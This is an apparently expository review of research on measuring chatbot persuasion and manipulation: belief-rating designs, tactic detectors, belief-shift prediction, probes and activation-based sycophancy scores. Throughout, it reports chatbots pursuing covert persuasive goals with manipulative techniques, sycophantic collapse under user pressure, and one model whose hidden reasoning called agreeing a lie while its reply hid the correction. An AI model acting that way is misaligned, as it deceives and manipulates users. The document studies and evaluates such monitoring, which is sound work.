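PersuasionTrace follows people for ten minutes at most, but *Talk2AI* (Carrillo, Taietta and colleagues, 2026) collected repeated ratings over a month. In spring 2025, 770 Italian adults had one conversation a week for four weeks, each with ten messages from the user and ten replies. Each participant kept the same topic (climate change, maths anxiety or health misinformation) and the same model (from OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepSeek or Mistral) throughout. The models had no instruction to argue for a particular side, but they did have a hidden instruction to point out fallacies in the user's opening message. The interface also encouraged users to challenge the replies.

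In *LLMs can persuade only psychologically susceptible humans on societal issues*, Carrillo, Citraro and colleagues (2026) asked participants after each conversation to rate how convinced they were of their initial arguments and how much the conversation had changed their opinion. Conviction mostly stayed the same, and people who began highly convinced rarely became much less so. The study's four numerical measures, which also covered how human the chatbot seemed and a hypothetical donation, typically changed by about 10 points out of 100 from one week to the next. Yet many participants, especially those who trusted language models more, reported that the conversations had changed their opinion considerably.

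The researchers interpret the reported opinion change as a sense of having been influenced, which may not reflect a lasting change of belief. That seems right, and it weakens the claim in their title. People who trust chatbots may be more willing to credit them with changing their minds. People also underreport change. In an earlier survey experiment with 965 students, many of those whose answers had changed said their opinions had not.

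The design also limits what the conviction ratings can show. Participants wrote down their opinion before the first conversation but did not rate their conviction until after it. If people move most in the first few minutes, as the 40 early movers seemed to, Talk2AI would have missed that change and recorded the stable period that followed. The study had no control group, so it can't separate the effect of the chatbots from the effect of thinking about climate change for four weeks in a row. Of the 2,644 people who registered, only 814 finished all four conversations, and the researchers kept 770 of them. Those who left may have reacted differently to the chatbots.

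### How asking can change the answer

A person who has just put the slider at 70 may hesitate to move it to 50 two minutes later because that looks inconsistent. Or they may work out what the study is about and start resisting the chatbot or humouring it. The question may also make them think harder about each message. Participants in PersuasionTrace knew from the start that they would rate the statement after every message, which Moore and colleagues acknowledge may encourage people to keep their answers stable.

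There is good experimental evidence that frequently asking people for their beliefs can make them less likely to change them. Yearsley and Pothos (2016), in *Intermediate Judgments Inhibit Belief Updating*, had 450 people read about a murder suspect. Nearly all thought at first that the suspect was innocent, and the analysis covers only those who did. They then read 12 weak pieces of evidence for guilt. One group gave a second verdict only at the end, and five others also gave verdicts along the way, after every one, two, three, four or six pieces. In general, the more often people gave a verdict, the more likely they were to answer "innocent" every time. If asking had no effect, they should have been less likely to do so, because each extra verdict is another chance to waver or press the wrong button.

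Yearsley and Pothos predicted this result with a formula borrowed from quantum physics. In its simplest form, the probability that the first verdict survives *N* judgments is cos²ᴺ(γ/*N*), where γ is the total strength of the evidence. With γ = 1, the probability is 29% for a single judgment at the end, 59% for two and 78% for four. The formula assumes that each judgment resets the person to a definite view, so later evidence has to start changing their mind from there. A wish to be consistent could produce much the same result without a quantum theory of the mind. But Yearsley and Pothos point out that, to match their formula, the memory of the last verdict would have to override the earlier evidence completely.

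Asking often can also make users give the latest message too much weight. In *Speak Last and Step-by-Step* (2025), Qiao and Lagnado gave 159 people four pieces of prosecution evidence and four of defence evidence. When people judged the probability of guilt after every piece, their final estimate was 67% if the prosecution came last and 48% if the defence did. When they judged only after each set of four, the order made no detectable difference. The order also made no detectable difference in a follow-up with 93 people, who judged the first set piece by piece and the second as a whole.

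These two experiments suggest different effects, and a chatbot conversation resembles both in some ways. A persuasive chatbot presents one side, like the evidence against Smith. But users answer on a sliding scale, as in the study by Qiao and Lagnado, so they can shift slightly without reversing a verdict. Participants in both experiments also did more than move a slider, since they had to justify each verdict in one and estimate the likelihood of each piece of evidence in the other. Frequent ratings could therefore make a chatbot look less persuasive than it is, or exaggerate the effect of its latest message.

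The evidence from surveys is more reassuring, but it comes from studies that asked far fewer questions. In *Repeated Measure Designs are Superior for (Most) Experimental Survey Research Applications*, Jordan, Ollerenshaw and Trexler (2025) repeated six classic political experiments with 13,163 people. They randomly assigned participants to answer the main question either both before and after the experimental material or only afterwards. Asking beforehand made the measured effects slightly but consistently smaller. An earlier set of six studies, *Increasing Precision in Survey Experiments Without Introducing Bias*, had found little to no bias. Jordan and colleagues still recommend the extra question in most cases because it makes estimates much more precise. This is a good reason to ask users for their beliefs before a conversation, but these studies didn't test the effect of interrupting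 a conversation after every message.

Knowing a study's purpose may affect participants' answers less than researchers fear. *Out of the Loop Again* (2025), a survey experiment on automated nuclear weapons systems, cites earlier work in which researchers varied how much they told participants about their hypotheses, with little effect on the results. But those participants were answering surveys, without a chatbot trying to persuade them.

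In *The AI's Poker Face*, people in a control group, who had no chatbot conversation between two ratings, gave very similar answers both times, with a correlation of 0.94. They may have had stable opinions, or they may have remembered their first answer and repeated it, and the correlation alone doesn't show which.

### Designs that would detect the effect of asking

An ordinary control group can't solve this problem. If both groups rate the statement after every message, subtracting the control group's change removes any effect of the questions alone, but not any effect they have on how people respond to persuasion, since only one group faces any. None of the five groups Moore and colleagues list rated the statement only before and after the conversation, so their data can't show whether the extra questions mattered.

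Researchers could find out by randomising two things at once: whether the chatbot persuades, and whether people give ratings throughout or only at the start and end. That makes four groups, and the quantity of interest is a difference between two effects:

effect of asking on persuasion = (persuaded − control, rated throughout) − (persuaded − control, rated at the ends)

If the result is negative, frequent ratings dampen persuasion. The drawback is that, with a standard deviation of 20 points in each group, a study would need about 1,400 people per group, or 5,600 in all, for an 80% chance of detecting a 3-point difference. Varying the number of questions, as Yearsley and Pothos did, would also show whether one or two interruptions are harmless and how many it takes to change the result.

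A less disruptive option is to interrupt each person only once, at a randomly chosen point. The average rating at each point, taken across different people, shows how the group's belief changes during the conversation. Researchers could compare these averages with those from people who rated the statement throughout. But this design can't track any individual's belief over time, so it couldn't identify people whose beliefs shifted early and then drifted back.

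Researchers can also make the question less conspicuous. Shen and colleagues mixed in distractor questions, asked for written reflections and used several measures of the outcome. That works at the end of a conversation, but doing it after every reply would fill the chat with survey questions.

Researchers could instead leave some users unasked and look for changes of stance in their messages. *Beyond One-Way Influence* (2025) breaks conversations into pairs of consecutive user messages with one chatbot reply in between, to examine how the user's stance changes after each reply. This would be a useful check on the ratings, but the two may not agree even when both are accurate, because people can concede an argument without changing their overall position by as much. For the same reason, *To Manipulate or Not* (2026), which studies debates between language models, distinguishes the stance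 a model takes in the dialogue from the rating it gives when asked directly.

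## Inferring influence from the transcript

A program can try to infer from a transcript, without interrupting the conversation, which tactics the chatbot used and how far the user's views moved. The transcript contains most of the evidence needed to identify the tactics, since they appear in the chatbot's messages, but its only evidence of a change in the user's views is what the user chose to type about it.

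### How a tactic detector works

A modern tactic detector is usually a language model with written instructions. Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues (2026), in *AI Watchdog*, describe one that controls an animated dog beside a chat window, which barks at suspicious replies. The detector looks for five "dark patterns", or ways of steering users against their own interests. It goes through three steps after each reply:

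1. The program sends the user's message and the chatbot's reply to a second language model, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, which takes no part in the conversation.
2. A prompt gives that model definitions of the five patterns. Sycophancy, for example, is hollow flattery of the user, and brand bias is several warm sentences for one option and a single plain one for the other. "Sneaking" means bringing in a topic the user never raised as though it followed naturally.
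3. The model returns one label, which is either the name of a pattern or "none".

With this design, adding a new tactic only requires writing another definition. But the model is given only one exchange at a time, so it can't detect pressure that builds up slowly. It also can't check whether the user raised a topic ten messages ago, and the definition of sneaking depends on that. Some tactics also depend on facts outside the conversation. A reply that cites researchers at Harvard could be worded the same way whether the evidence is real or invented.

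Poonsiriwong and colleagues chose Llama after testing nine openly available models on 90 turns each. A script told the chatbot which pattern to use and when. Llama matched the script on 92% of turns, with two missed patterns and five false alarms. A detector can catch every pattern by flagging almost everything. The least accurate model missed none, but it raised 54 false alarms and matched the script on only 40% of turns.

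In the main experiment, where 150 people used the scripted chatbot to plan a trip and research a work presentation, the detector's agreement with the script fell to about 80%. Some drop was likely, because the earlier score was the best of nine on a small test and so was partly luck. Even 80% is less impressive than it sounds, because a program that never flagged anything would have agreed with the script 64% of the time. The script called for a pattern in only 10 of the 28 replies each person saw.

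### Agreement beyond chance

Cohen's kappa is a measure of agreement that corrects for this problem. Let *p*ₒ be the share of cases on which two labellers agree, and *p*ₑ the share on which they would agree if their labels were unrelated. Then:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce.

For the 30 people in the Watchdog experiment who received warnings during the chat and could dismiss them without replying, the detector missed an average of 1.27 of the 10 scripted patterns per person and raised 4.07 false alarms on the other 18 replies. It matched the script on 22.66 of 28 replies, or 81%. The detector flagged 46% of replies, and 36% contained scripted patterns, so unrelated labels at those rates would agree 0.46 × 0.36 + 0.54 × 0.64 = 51% of the time. Kappa is (0.81 − 0.51) / (1 − 0.51), or about 0.61.

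Human readers did better on this material. Two of the researchers labelled 150 replies without seeing the script. Their kappa for whether a reply contained a pattern was 0.78 with each other and 0.88 with the script.

Smith and colleagues had much less success labelling replies from the chatbot they built to nudge people towards harmful choices. Two of them independently labelled 100 replies, with kappas of 0.35 to 0.49. A language-model classifier hardly agreed with them (kappas of 0.01 to 0.11), so they gave up on a classifier and took the tags from the chatbot's own plan.

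The difference probably comes largely from how the two chatbots produced their tactics. Watchdog's script required the chatbot to claim a lived memory or physical sensation at one point in each task. The detector's definition of that pattern, a claim to feeling, memory or lived experience, matched this instruction almost exactly. Smith and colleagues let their chatbot choose among 17 tactics or use none, and told it to back off when the user resisted. They had also made it subtler after early testers saw through it.

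A longer list of tactics also gives labellers more ways to disagree. If a chatbot mentions that everyone in the user's field is already investing, one labeller may call it peer pressure, another an appeal to popularity, and a third just a relevant fact. Shen and colleagues, whose list of tactics Smith and colleagues borrowed, had two trained labellers classify 98 turns, and they chose the same label 55% of the time. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure related to kappa where 0 also means chance-level agreement, was 0.47. The same labellers agreed much more on how strongly the chatbot was pursuing a hidden aim, with an alpha of 0.80, though they rated only 17 conversations for this. Labellers may find it easier to see where a conversation is heading than to name the tactic in each reply.

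Kappa can be low even when labellers rarely disagree, because when nearly every reply contains a tactic, they will often agree by chance. Suppose two people each flag 90 of 100 replies. Their labels would match 82% of the time by chance, so actual agreement of 85% would give a kappa of only 0.17. We therefore can't tell from Smith and colleagues' kappas how many replies received matching labels, but the kappas do show that the classifier was close to useless for distinguishing one reply from another in this set.

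Akbulut and colleagues found the same contrast between clear and subtle cases with a detector for eight manipulative techniques, including false urgency and appeals to guilt. The detector was 95% accurate on clear examples labelled by experts. Its accuracy fell to 57% on a harder set of replies, which an earlier version had flagged and non-experts had labelled. When experts labelled a few of these hard cases, they agreed more with the detector than with the non-experts, which Akbulut and colleagues take as a sign that the detector is more stable than lay readers. But the experts' alpha with the detector was only 0.15, so there may be no settled answer for a detector to learn on replies like these.

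### How rare manipulation makes most alerts false

A test in which a third of replies are manipulative overstates how well a detector would perform in ordinary use. For the 30 people in the example above, the detector caught 10 − 1.27 = 8.73 scripted patterns and raised 4.07 false alarms, so about 68% of its 12.80 alerts were correct.

Now suppose that only one reply in 100 is manipulative and the detector's error rates stay the same. It catches 87% of manipulative replies and wrongly flags 23% of harmless ones (4.07 / 18). Among 1,000 replies, it catches about 9 of the 10 manipulative ones but also flags about 224 of the 990 harmless ones, so only about one alert in 27 is correct.

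The detector is just as good in the second case, but there are far more harmless replies for it to flag by mistake. For half the alerts to be right, its false alarm rate would have to fall from 23% to below 1%.

The figure of one in 100 is only an illustration, but it is plausible. When Akbulut and colleagues told a chatbot to help a simulated user reach a decision, without instructing it to persuade, their detector flagged a manipulative technique in 1.9% of replies, and some of those may have been false alarms. A chatbot with a hidden sales target would presumably use such techniques more often, so a larger share of the alerts about it would be correct.

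The calculation assumes that the replies followed Watchdog's script, but the language model that wrote them during the conversation sometimes failed to produce the pattern it had been told to use. The two human readers each found a pattern in 88% of the scripted replies they checked, and in 2% of those that were supposed to be neutral. At these rates, about 1.2 of the 10 scripted patterns in the 28 replies never appeared, and about 0.4 of the 18 neutral replies contained one. Depending on which of these replies the detector flagged, between 59% and 71% of its alerts were right. If one reply in 100 were manipulative, between about one alert in 35 and one in 21 would be right. Departures from the script therefore explain few of the detector's false alarms, since human readers would also have called nearly all of those replies harmless.

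It may be better to use such a detector to count alerts over a long conversation, since a chatbot with a standing hidden aim will probably try to influence the user more than once. At a false alarm rate of 23%, 28 harmless replies would set off about 6 alerts, while the scripted conversations set off about 13. But false alarms cluster. Their number varied more from person to person (a standard deviation of 2.26) than it would if each harmless reply had the same independent chance of setting one off (about 1.8). Some harmless conversations would therefore produce long runs of alerts, perhaps because the chatbot is chatty or the user keeps asking it to compare products.

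### Propensity and efficacy

Even a perfect tactic detector would measure only what the chatbot did. Akbulut and colleagues distinguish propensity (how often a model uses manipulative techniques) from efficacy (how much people's beliefs or actions change as a result). They measured both in experiments with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. Participants discussed a public policy, a choice between two fictitious investment funds or a choice between two fictitious food supplements.

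The chatbot ran on Google's Gemini 3 Pro and always had a covert goal, such as winning support for a policy. One version had instructions to use specific manipulative techniques. The other had instructions only to pursue the goal without deceiving people or inventing misinformation. The control group read one-sided information cards.

The researchers counted a belief as strengthened if a person who started neutral or on the favoured side moved at least halfway to that end of the scale. They counted it as flipped if a person who started on the other side crossed the midpoint. Afterwards, people could sign a petition and give up part of their bonus as a donation. The results for public policy were:

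| | Told to manipulate | Given only the goal | Information cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replies with a manipulative technique | 30.3% | 8.8% | – |
| Belief strengthened | 56% | 55% | 47% |
| Belief flipped | 49% | 46% | 31% |
| Signed a petition | 40% | 39% | 34% |
| Donated | 15% | 15% | 12% |

The first version used manipulative techniques more than three times as often as the second, yet the outcomes were nearly the same. None of the differences between the two versions was statistically significant. Someone relying only on a tactic detector would have concluded that the first version was much more influential.

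In policy conversations, the gap between the versions in flipped beliefs could plausibly be anywhere from −2 to +10 points, so the experiment doesn't prove that manipulation adds nothing. Instructions to manipulate made a clear difference in the other two subjects. In finance, the version told to manipulate strengthened 49% of beliefs, compared with 42% for the other version and 17% for the cards. In health, it flipped 55% of preferences, compared with 41% for the other version and 46% for the cards. But the researchers had checked their detector only on policy conversations, so they counted manipulative techniques only there, and we don't know whether the chatbot also used more of them in finance and health. The finding that a chatbot can manipulate more often (propensity) without persuading more (efficacy) therefore rests mainly on one subject out of three.

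In the policy conversations, Akbulut and colleagues also correlated individual techniques with outcomes. People were less likely to change their beliefs when the chatbot appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to when it disparaged a group of people or cast doubt on sources such as the news media. In its summary of the research, Google DeepMind (2026) suggests that some tactics may be more likely to lead to harmful outcomes, but says this needs further study. That caution is justified because no technique had a significant association with signing or donating, and the correlations with belief could also reflect reverse causation, as with the appeals to authority that Moore and colleagues studied.

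A chatbot's influence also depends on the user. For every subject and every outcome, results differed between at least two of the countries, and people in India usually differed from those in the UK and the US. A detector that processes only the chatbot's words will give the same reading for two users who react to those words in opposite ways.

### Tactic labels compared with real belief shifts

Shen and colleagues tested more directly whether existing detectors track changes in belief. Their dataset, PUPPET, contains conversations between GPT-4o and 1,035 people in the US and the UK. The chatbot had a harmful hidden aim for some people, such as making them more dependent on it, a prosocial hidden aim for others, and no hidden aim for the rest. In each case, the chatbot either tailored its replies to a personal profile or didn't.

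The researchers applied prompts from four earlier projects on manipulation and persuasion to the transcripts and compared the results with the size of each person's belief shift, ignoring its direction. A detector developed on film dialogue had a correlation of −0.02 with the size of the shift, one for courtroom manipulation had 0.04, and one for lying by AI systems had 0.01. Ratings of how truthful, authentic and fair the chatbot was did no better.

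The best correlation was 0.14, which is too large to be chance in a sample of this size but accounts for only about 2% of the variation. It came from a prompt in *How Do LLMs Persuade?* (Jaipersaud, Krueger and Lubana, 2025) that asks for a rating of overall persuasiveness from 1 to 5 and doesn't label tactics. No other text-based measure tracked the shifts even slightly.

Part of the reason may be that belief shifts varied widely, with a standard deviation of about 22 points. Suppose that the chatbot's true effect varied from person to person with a standard deviation of 8 points, and that the rest of the variation was unrelated to the conversation. A program that measured each person's true effect exactly would then have a correlation of only 8 / 22, or about 0.36, with the measured shifts. Correlations near zero are still poor compared with 0.36, but a correlation close to 1 is not a realistic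 goal for a tactic detector.

A count of tactics displayed beside a chat therefore needs an accurate label. The summary screen that Smith and colleagues designed gives an overall "influence level". Their interface collects no belief ratings during the conversation, so the level can only reflect what the chatbot was doing, and "manipulation attempts" would be a more accurate label.

### Predicting the shift itself

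If tactic labels don't reveal how far someone moved, a program can try to estimate the movement directly, as the four language models tested by Shen and colleagues did. Their predictions correlated with the real shifts far better than any detector's output. The average misses are less encouraging:

| Prediction | Correlation with real shift | Average miss (points) | Average predicted shift |
|---|---|---|---|
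| GPT-4o | 0.46 | 14.3 | +2.0 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.44 | 16.6 | +6.1 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.41 | 15.9 | +5.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 0.38 | 15.6 | +3.2 |
| "No change" for everyone | – | 15.7 | 0 |

The last row shows a simple benchmark, a program that always predicts no change. Its average error would be 15.7 points, because that is how far people's ratings moved on average, ignoring direction. GPT-4o did slightly better than this and DeepSeek about the same, while Gemini and Llama did slightly worse. The benchmark is hard to beat because many people barely moved, and predicting a change for any of them adds to the average error. Newer models may do better, since all four are well behind those available in late 2026. For now, the predictions can help researchers rank conversations, but they are too imprecise to be used to tell an individual user how far their rating has moved.

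The real shifts averaged +3.3 points. An average of signed shifts shows how far each model leans towards predicting more agreement with the statement, but not how much change it predicts overall, because rises and falls cancel out. A model could predict enormous changes for everyone and still average +2. The averages therefore aren't enough to support Shen and colleagues' conclusion that GPT-4o underestimates how much people change and that Gemini and Llama overestimate it.

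There is a bigger problem with the correlations, which is that the models knew the starting rating. Because of regression to the mean, high ratings tend to fall and low ones to rise whatever the chatbot does. If ratings are equally spread out before and after the conversation, the correlation between the starting rating and the shift is:

*r* = −(standard deviation of shifts) / (2 × standard deviation of ratings)

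Ratings scattered evenly from 0 to 100 have a standard deviation of about 29 points. With shifts of 22 points, *r* is about −0.38. A program that predicted, without reading the transcript, that high ratings would fall and low ones rise could therefore reach a correlation of 0.38, as high as DeepSeek's. Shen and colleagues write that the content of the conversation alone carries a meaningful signal. They may well be right, since it is often clear from the transcript which way the chatbot was pushing. Researchers could measure how much the conversation adds by giving the same models only the starting rating and the statement.

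The comparison with tactic detectors was also uneven. The detectors had no starting rating, and Shen and colleagues compared them only with the size of the shift, but compared the belief predictions with both its size and direction. The gap between 0.14 and 0.46 therefore exaggerates the advantage of asking a model about belief rather than tactics.

Adding the person's demographics, personality scores and moral values to the prompt hardly helped the models. GPT-4o's correlation went from 0.460 to 0.453 and Gemini's from 0.409 to 0.410. Only DeepSeek's rose noticeably, from 0.38 to 0.42. The type of conversation may matter more. GPT-4o did best, at 0.54, when the chatbot tailored its replies and had a harmful aim. When it tailored them and had a prosocial aim, no model exceeded 0.34. Shen and colleagues suggest that the effects of blatant steering are easier to predict. If so, predictions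 would be least reliable for the subtle steering that users are most likely to miss. With about 170 people in each group, though, the correlations for each type of conversation are uncertain by 0.1 or more.

### Finding the turn where someone is persuaded

A prediction for the whole conversation doesn't show when the user moved. A language model could answer that question again after every message, but this is slow and expensive. Jaipersaud and colleagues used linear probes instead. A linear probe is a simple formula that turns a list of a model's activations, *h*, into a probability. It multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total to a value between 0 and 1:

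probability of persuasion = 1 / (1 + e^−(*w*·*h* + *b*))

Training finds the weights *w* and the constant *b* that give high probabilities to conversations in which someone was persuaded and low probabilities to the rest. The language model doesn't change. Jaipersaud and colleagues trained their probe on about 100 conversations of each kind, all written by GPT-4o, using activations from a small Llama model. They then applied it to the first turn of a new conversation, to the first two turns, and so on, to plot how the probability changes over the conversation.

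The Llama model only read these conversations, so the method doesn't require access to the chatbot's internals, unlike methods that read the chatbot's own traits from its activations. In principle, a browser tool could use the method to monitor a closed commercial product. But the tool would have to run the reading model itself, and the study's speed comparison leaves out the time this takes because it assumes the activations already exist.

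The researchers tested the probe on dialogues of about 20 turns in which one person asked another to give to a charity. They measured how often the probe scored a randomly chosen persuaded conversation higher than an unpersuaded one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The probe did best at turns 8, 10 and 12, when people typically said whether they would donate. In shorter dialogues between two language models, it did poorly until near the end and was perfect at the second-last turn, because the simulated listeners stayed sceptical and then gave in. A researcher who studied only simulated users would therefore have looked for persuasion too late in the human conversations.

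In one of the human dialogues, the probe's estimate of persuasion fell sharply, as it should have, when the listener wrote "I just can't see doing that". It rose again when the two people said goodbye and one wished the other a nice day, although neither had changed their mind. The probe had partly learned to recognise a friendly tone. When asked directly, the Llama model also became less accurate as polite closing messages accumulated after the decision.

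Because most people in both datasets were persuaded, Jaipersaud and colleagues had GPT-4.1 write extra conversations in which the persuasion failed. This makes the scores harder to interpret, because in the human dialogues a probe could score well partly by telling machine-written text from human text, without recognising a refusal.

They also trained a probe to label each stage of a conversation as an appeal to logic, emotion or credibility. GPT-4 and a human annotator agreed on these labels with a kappa of only 0.33, so the researchers judged the probe by how closely its output matched that of another language model, GPT-4.1-Nano. The probe matched it more closely than the Llama model did when asked directly. But the probe and GPT-4.1-Nano could agree because they make the same mistakes, and GPT-4.1-Nano seemed to count greetings as emotional appeals.

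The persuasion probe locates the turn at which someone reveals a decision in writing. For a request to donate, that is close to what a researcher wants to know. But someone who asks a chatbot about investing may never announce a decision, and may have changed their mind several messages before typing anything that shows it. Researchers could check how much this matters by running a probe on conversations with a belief rating after every reply, like those Moore and colleagues collected, to see whether the probe's output changes when the ratings do.

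## Detecting drift in the chatbot's behaviour

A tactic detector labels one reply at a time. To detect behavioural drift, researchers have to score many replies on the same scale and track the scores through the conversation. They can score either the text of the replies or the model's activations as it generates them.

### Following a chatbot's stance

*SPINE* (Tang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tests how firmly chatbots hold a correct position when a user keeps disagreeing. A language model plays a user with a mistaken belief, for example about how stoplights detect cars. This user responds to every reply with a new argument and never gives in. Another model, Claude Sonnet 5, scores each reply from 4 (the chatbot states the correct position and rejects the false one) to 0 (it asserts the false one as a general truth). A score of 0 counts as a collapse and ends the conversation. A person labelled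 100 of the replies as collapsed or not, and agreed well with Claude (kappa = 0.76).

These are the shares of conversations that had collapsed, for 100 questions with a false assumption built in:

| Model | By reply 5 | By reply 10 | By reply 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25% | 45% | 65% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42% | 62% | 74% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 50% | 76% | 92% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51% | 93% | 97% |

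The figures include two to eight questions per model where even the first reply lacked the correct answer. All four models did better when the user assumed a stereotype was true, but still collapsed in 20% to 62% of conversations by reply 25.

Tang and colleagues conclude that short tests underestimate sycophancy, and the table supports this. But it doesn't show that chatbots become more likely to give in as a conversation goes on, because it reports a running total, which can only rise. GPT-5.6 Terra collapsed in 25% of conversations during the first five replies and in 27% of the remaining ones during the next five. After that, the rate for each five replies was only 11% to 17%, perhaps because it had already abandoned the positions that were hardest to defend. A decline in the strength scores did not reliably predict a later collapse.

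The chatbot's position weakened in 44% of the turns in which the simulated user appealed to emotion, compared with 20% to 26% for other kinds of pressure. The simulated user chose when to use each tactic, so timing may explain part of the gap.

### Telling drift from a justified change

The user in these conversations is always wrong, so every concession is a mistake. Real users are sometimes right, and a chatbot that changes its position may have learned something. The scoring rules in *FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues, 2026) account for this. In one example, a team lead suspects that a colleague missed a deadline on purpose. If the team lead only insists, the chatbot should keep saying that nobody has shown intent. If the team lead produces a verified message in which the colleague admits it, the chatbot must change its view to pass the test.

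They also score separately whether the chatbot acknowledges the user's feelings. The eight models they tested tended to give in under sustained pressure, or to become cold and dismissive when instructed to put accuracy first. On a scale that measured only sycophancy, the cold responses would look like a pure improvement. The failure rates probably overstate the problem in ordinary use, because the researchers wrote two versions of each scenario and, whenever they could, kept one that a DeepSeek model had failed.

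A chatbot's manner may also change just because the conversation has become long. In *ContextEcho*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) separated the effect of length from the effect of content in 57 real working sessions, most of them programming. At various points they copied the session so far and asked the copy an unrelated question, such as what its favourite programming language was. They then discarded the copy, so the question couldn't affect the rest of the session. Researchers can't do this when they ask people for belief ratings, because they can't copy a person.

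A language model scored each answer from 0 to 3 for how closely it kept to the usual manner of an assistant. Ding and colleagues then asked the same questions after meaningless filler text of the same length:

drift = average score after filler − average score after the real session

In one session with 1,242 turns, the gap for one model averaged 0.72 points. It was present at the first of 12 measurement points and didn't grow steadily after that. Of 23 models tested on that session, 17 showed a gap of at least 0.30. But text from unrelated sessions had a similar effect, so the gap seems to come from any real content in the conversation. A meter that compares every reply with the first one could therefore register drift in almost any substantial chat. It would be fairer to compare the replies with those from an equally long conversation about something neutral.

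Researchers can compute drift in meaning without a judge. *SPASM* (2026) describes a method in which researchers ask a simulated character the same questions before and during a conversation. A program converts each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together. Drift is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between the new embedding and the original one, so it is 0 if the two point the same way and 1 if they are at right angles. The measure takes little computation, but it captures only how far an answer's meaning has moved, not whether the answer has become more flattering, more hostile or merely different in topic.

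### Argument and accommodation in voice conversations

*The AI's Poker Face* measures both the chatbot's behaviour and the user's beliefs, which few studies do. It also separates what the chatbot argues from how it accommodates the user. In its experiment, 616 people in the UK rated feminism on a scale from 0 (has not gone far enough) to 10 (has gone too far). Most then spoke with GPT-4o for up to 12 minutes, while a control group recorded a short statement of their own views. The researchers told one version of the chatbot to maintain that feminism has not gone far enough, told another to maintain that it has gone too far, and gave a third no stance. They did not instruct any version to persuade.

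Gemini 2.5 Pro then coded each transcript for six techniques, such as introducing evidence, hedging and changing the subject. It also recorded whether the chatbot engaged with the user's reasons and whether the chatbot was sycophantic, meaning it reinforced the user's opinion or softened its disagreement until the opinion went unchallenged. Gemini's labels matched a researcher's 92% of the time on 19 test transcripts.

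| | "Not far enough" | No stance | "Too far" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opinion shift relative to control group | −0.96 | −0.37 | +0.38 |
| Chatbot introduced new evidence | 98% | 73% | 88% |
| Chatbot engaged with user's reasons | 85% | 74% | 52% |
| Chatbot was sycophantic | 87% | 98% | 87% |

Even the chatbot without a stance shifted people's views by about a third of a point. The version arguing that feminism has gone too far was evasive. It hedged in 89% of conversations, changed the subject in 55%, and engaged with the reasons of only about a quarter of the users who disagreed with it. Yet people found all three versions about equally persuasive, so their impressions would have been a poor guide to how far their views had shifted.

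Sycophancy made people feel that the chatbot agreed with them, but it had no detectable association with opinion change. The estimate was −0.05 points, with a standard error of 0.25, so an effect of nearly half a point in either direction is still plausible. That would be larger than the effect of the "too far" version. The estimate is imprecise because only about 40 of the 452 conversations were free of sycophancy. Flattery might also entrench people on both sides, and those shifts would cancel out in an average. The researchers checked for this and found no sign of it, but the small number of conversations without sycophancy limits that test too.

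Gemini coded whole conversations, so its labels can't show drift within a conversation. To measure drift, the researchers used embeddings to calculate how far each turn had moved from the opening turns. Users moved further than the chatbot did. In the "too far" version, the chatbot moved steadily away from the opening and, late in the conversation, closer to the user. The results for late turns are uncertain because they come from a minority of unusually long conversations. The chatbot may also have moved closer by following the user to a new topic without conceding anything.

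### Reading a trait from activations

Scores based on replies can miss what the model worked out before replying. In one conversation that Tang and colleagues collected, DeepSeek V4 Pro gave in to the user about stoplights in its twelfth reply. Its written reasoning, which an ordinary user might never open, described agreeing as a lie and included a planned correction, but the reply left the correction out. For the models with readable reasoning, the reasoning still contained the correct position in 50% to 89% of the cases where the model gave in, depending on the model and the type of question.

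Karny and colleagues looked for such hidden dispositions in the activations of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They chose six traits: empathy, toxicity, sycophancy, romanticness, sophistication and roboticness. For each trait they wrote five pairs of system prompts, the standing instructions a chatbot receives before a conversation. They wrote one prompt in each pair to elicit the trait and the other to elicit its opposite. The model answered 40 questions under every prompt, which gave 400 replies per trait, and a language model filtered out replies that didn't match their prompt. The direction *v* is the difference between the average activations for replies showing the trait and for replies showing its opposite.

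During a conversation, the program takes the activations *a* at the end of the user's message and computes the behavioural score:

*s* = (*a* · *v*) / |*v*|²

Here *a* · *v* means multiplying the matching numbers in the two lists and adding up the results, and |*v*|² is *v* · *v*.

A real model has thousands of activations at each layer, but two are enough to illustrate the formula. Suppose sycophantic replies average (4, 5) and honest replies average (1, 1). Then *v* = (3, 4) and |*v*|² = 9 + 16 = 25. If the current activations are (2, 1), the score is (2 × 3 + 1 × 4) / 25 = 0.4. If they change to (4, 2), the score doubles to 0.8. If they change to (6, −2) instead, the score is still (18 − 8) / 25 = 0.4, even though the change is large, because it is at right angles to *v*.

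The example also shows a problem with the zero point. The sycophantic average scores 32 / 25 = 1.28 and the honest average scores 7 / 25 = 0.28. Dividing by |*v*|² always puts the two averages exactly 1 apart, but zero need not fall halfway between them. The interface labels every positive score "sycophantic" and every negative one "honest", so it would label a score of 0.4 "sycophantic" even though 0.4 is close to the honest average. Karny and colleagues rescale the scores using the extremes they found in simulated conversations, but this doesn't move the zero point. A rise or fall between turns is therefore easier to trust than the label.

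### Testing the scores

To validate the scores, Karny and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write 100 system prompts for each trait, ten at each of ten levels of intensity. A straight line fitted between the intended level and the score accounted for at least 90% of the variation for all six traits (R² ≥ 0.90). Three people also rated 60 of the prompts, and their ratings differed from the intended levels by about one point out of ten on average, so the levels were reasonably accurate.

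This is good evidence that the score tracks how strongly the instructions call for a trait. But the test compared the scores with the instructions, and a chatbot may not follow its instructions equally well at every level. The test also can't validate the zero point, because adding a constant to every score would leave the fit equally good. The researchers used the same data to choose which layer of the model to read, which makes the fit look slightly better than it would on new data.

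In a second test, closer to real use, the researchers simulated conversations in which each user message aimed to bring out a trait or its opposite, and measured how much the trait's score changed. With a helpful assistant persona, messages meant to bring out empathy raised the empathy score by 0.66. Messages meant to bring out sycophancy raised the sycophancy score by only 0.06 with the assistant persona and 0.14 with a role-playing persona. Messages meant to bring out honesty lowered the honesty score by 0.23 with the assistant persona and 0.14 with the role-playing one.

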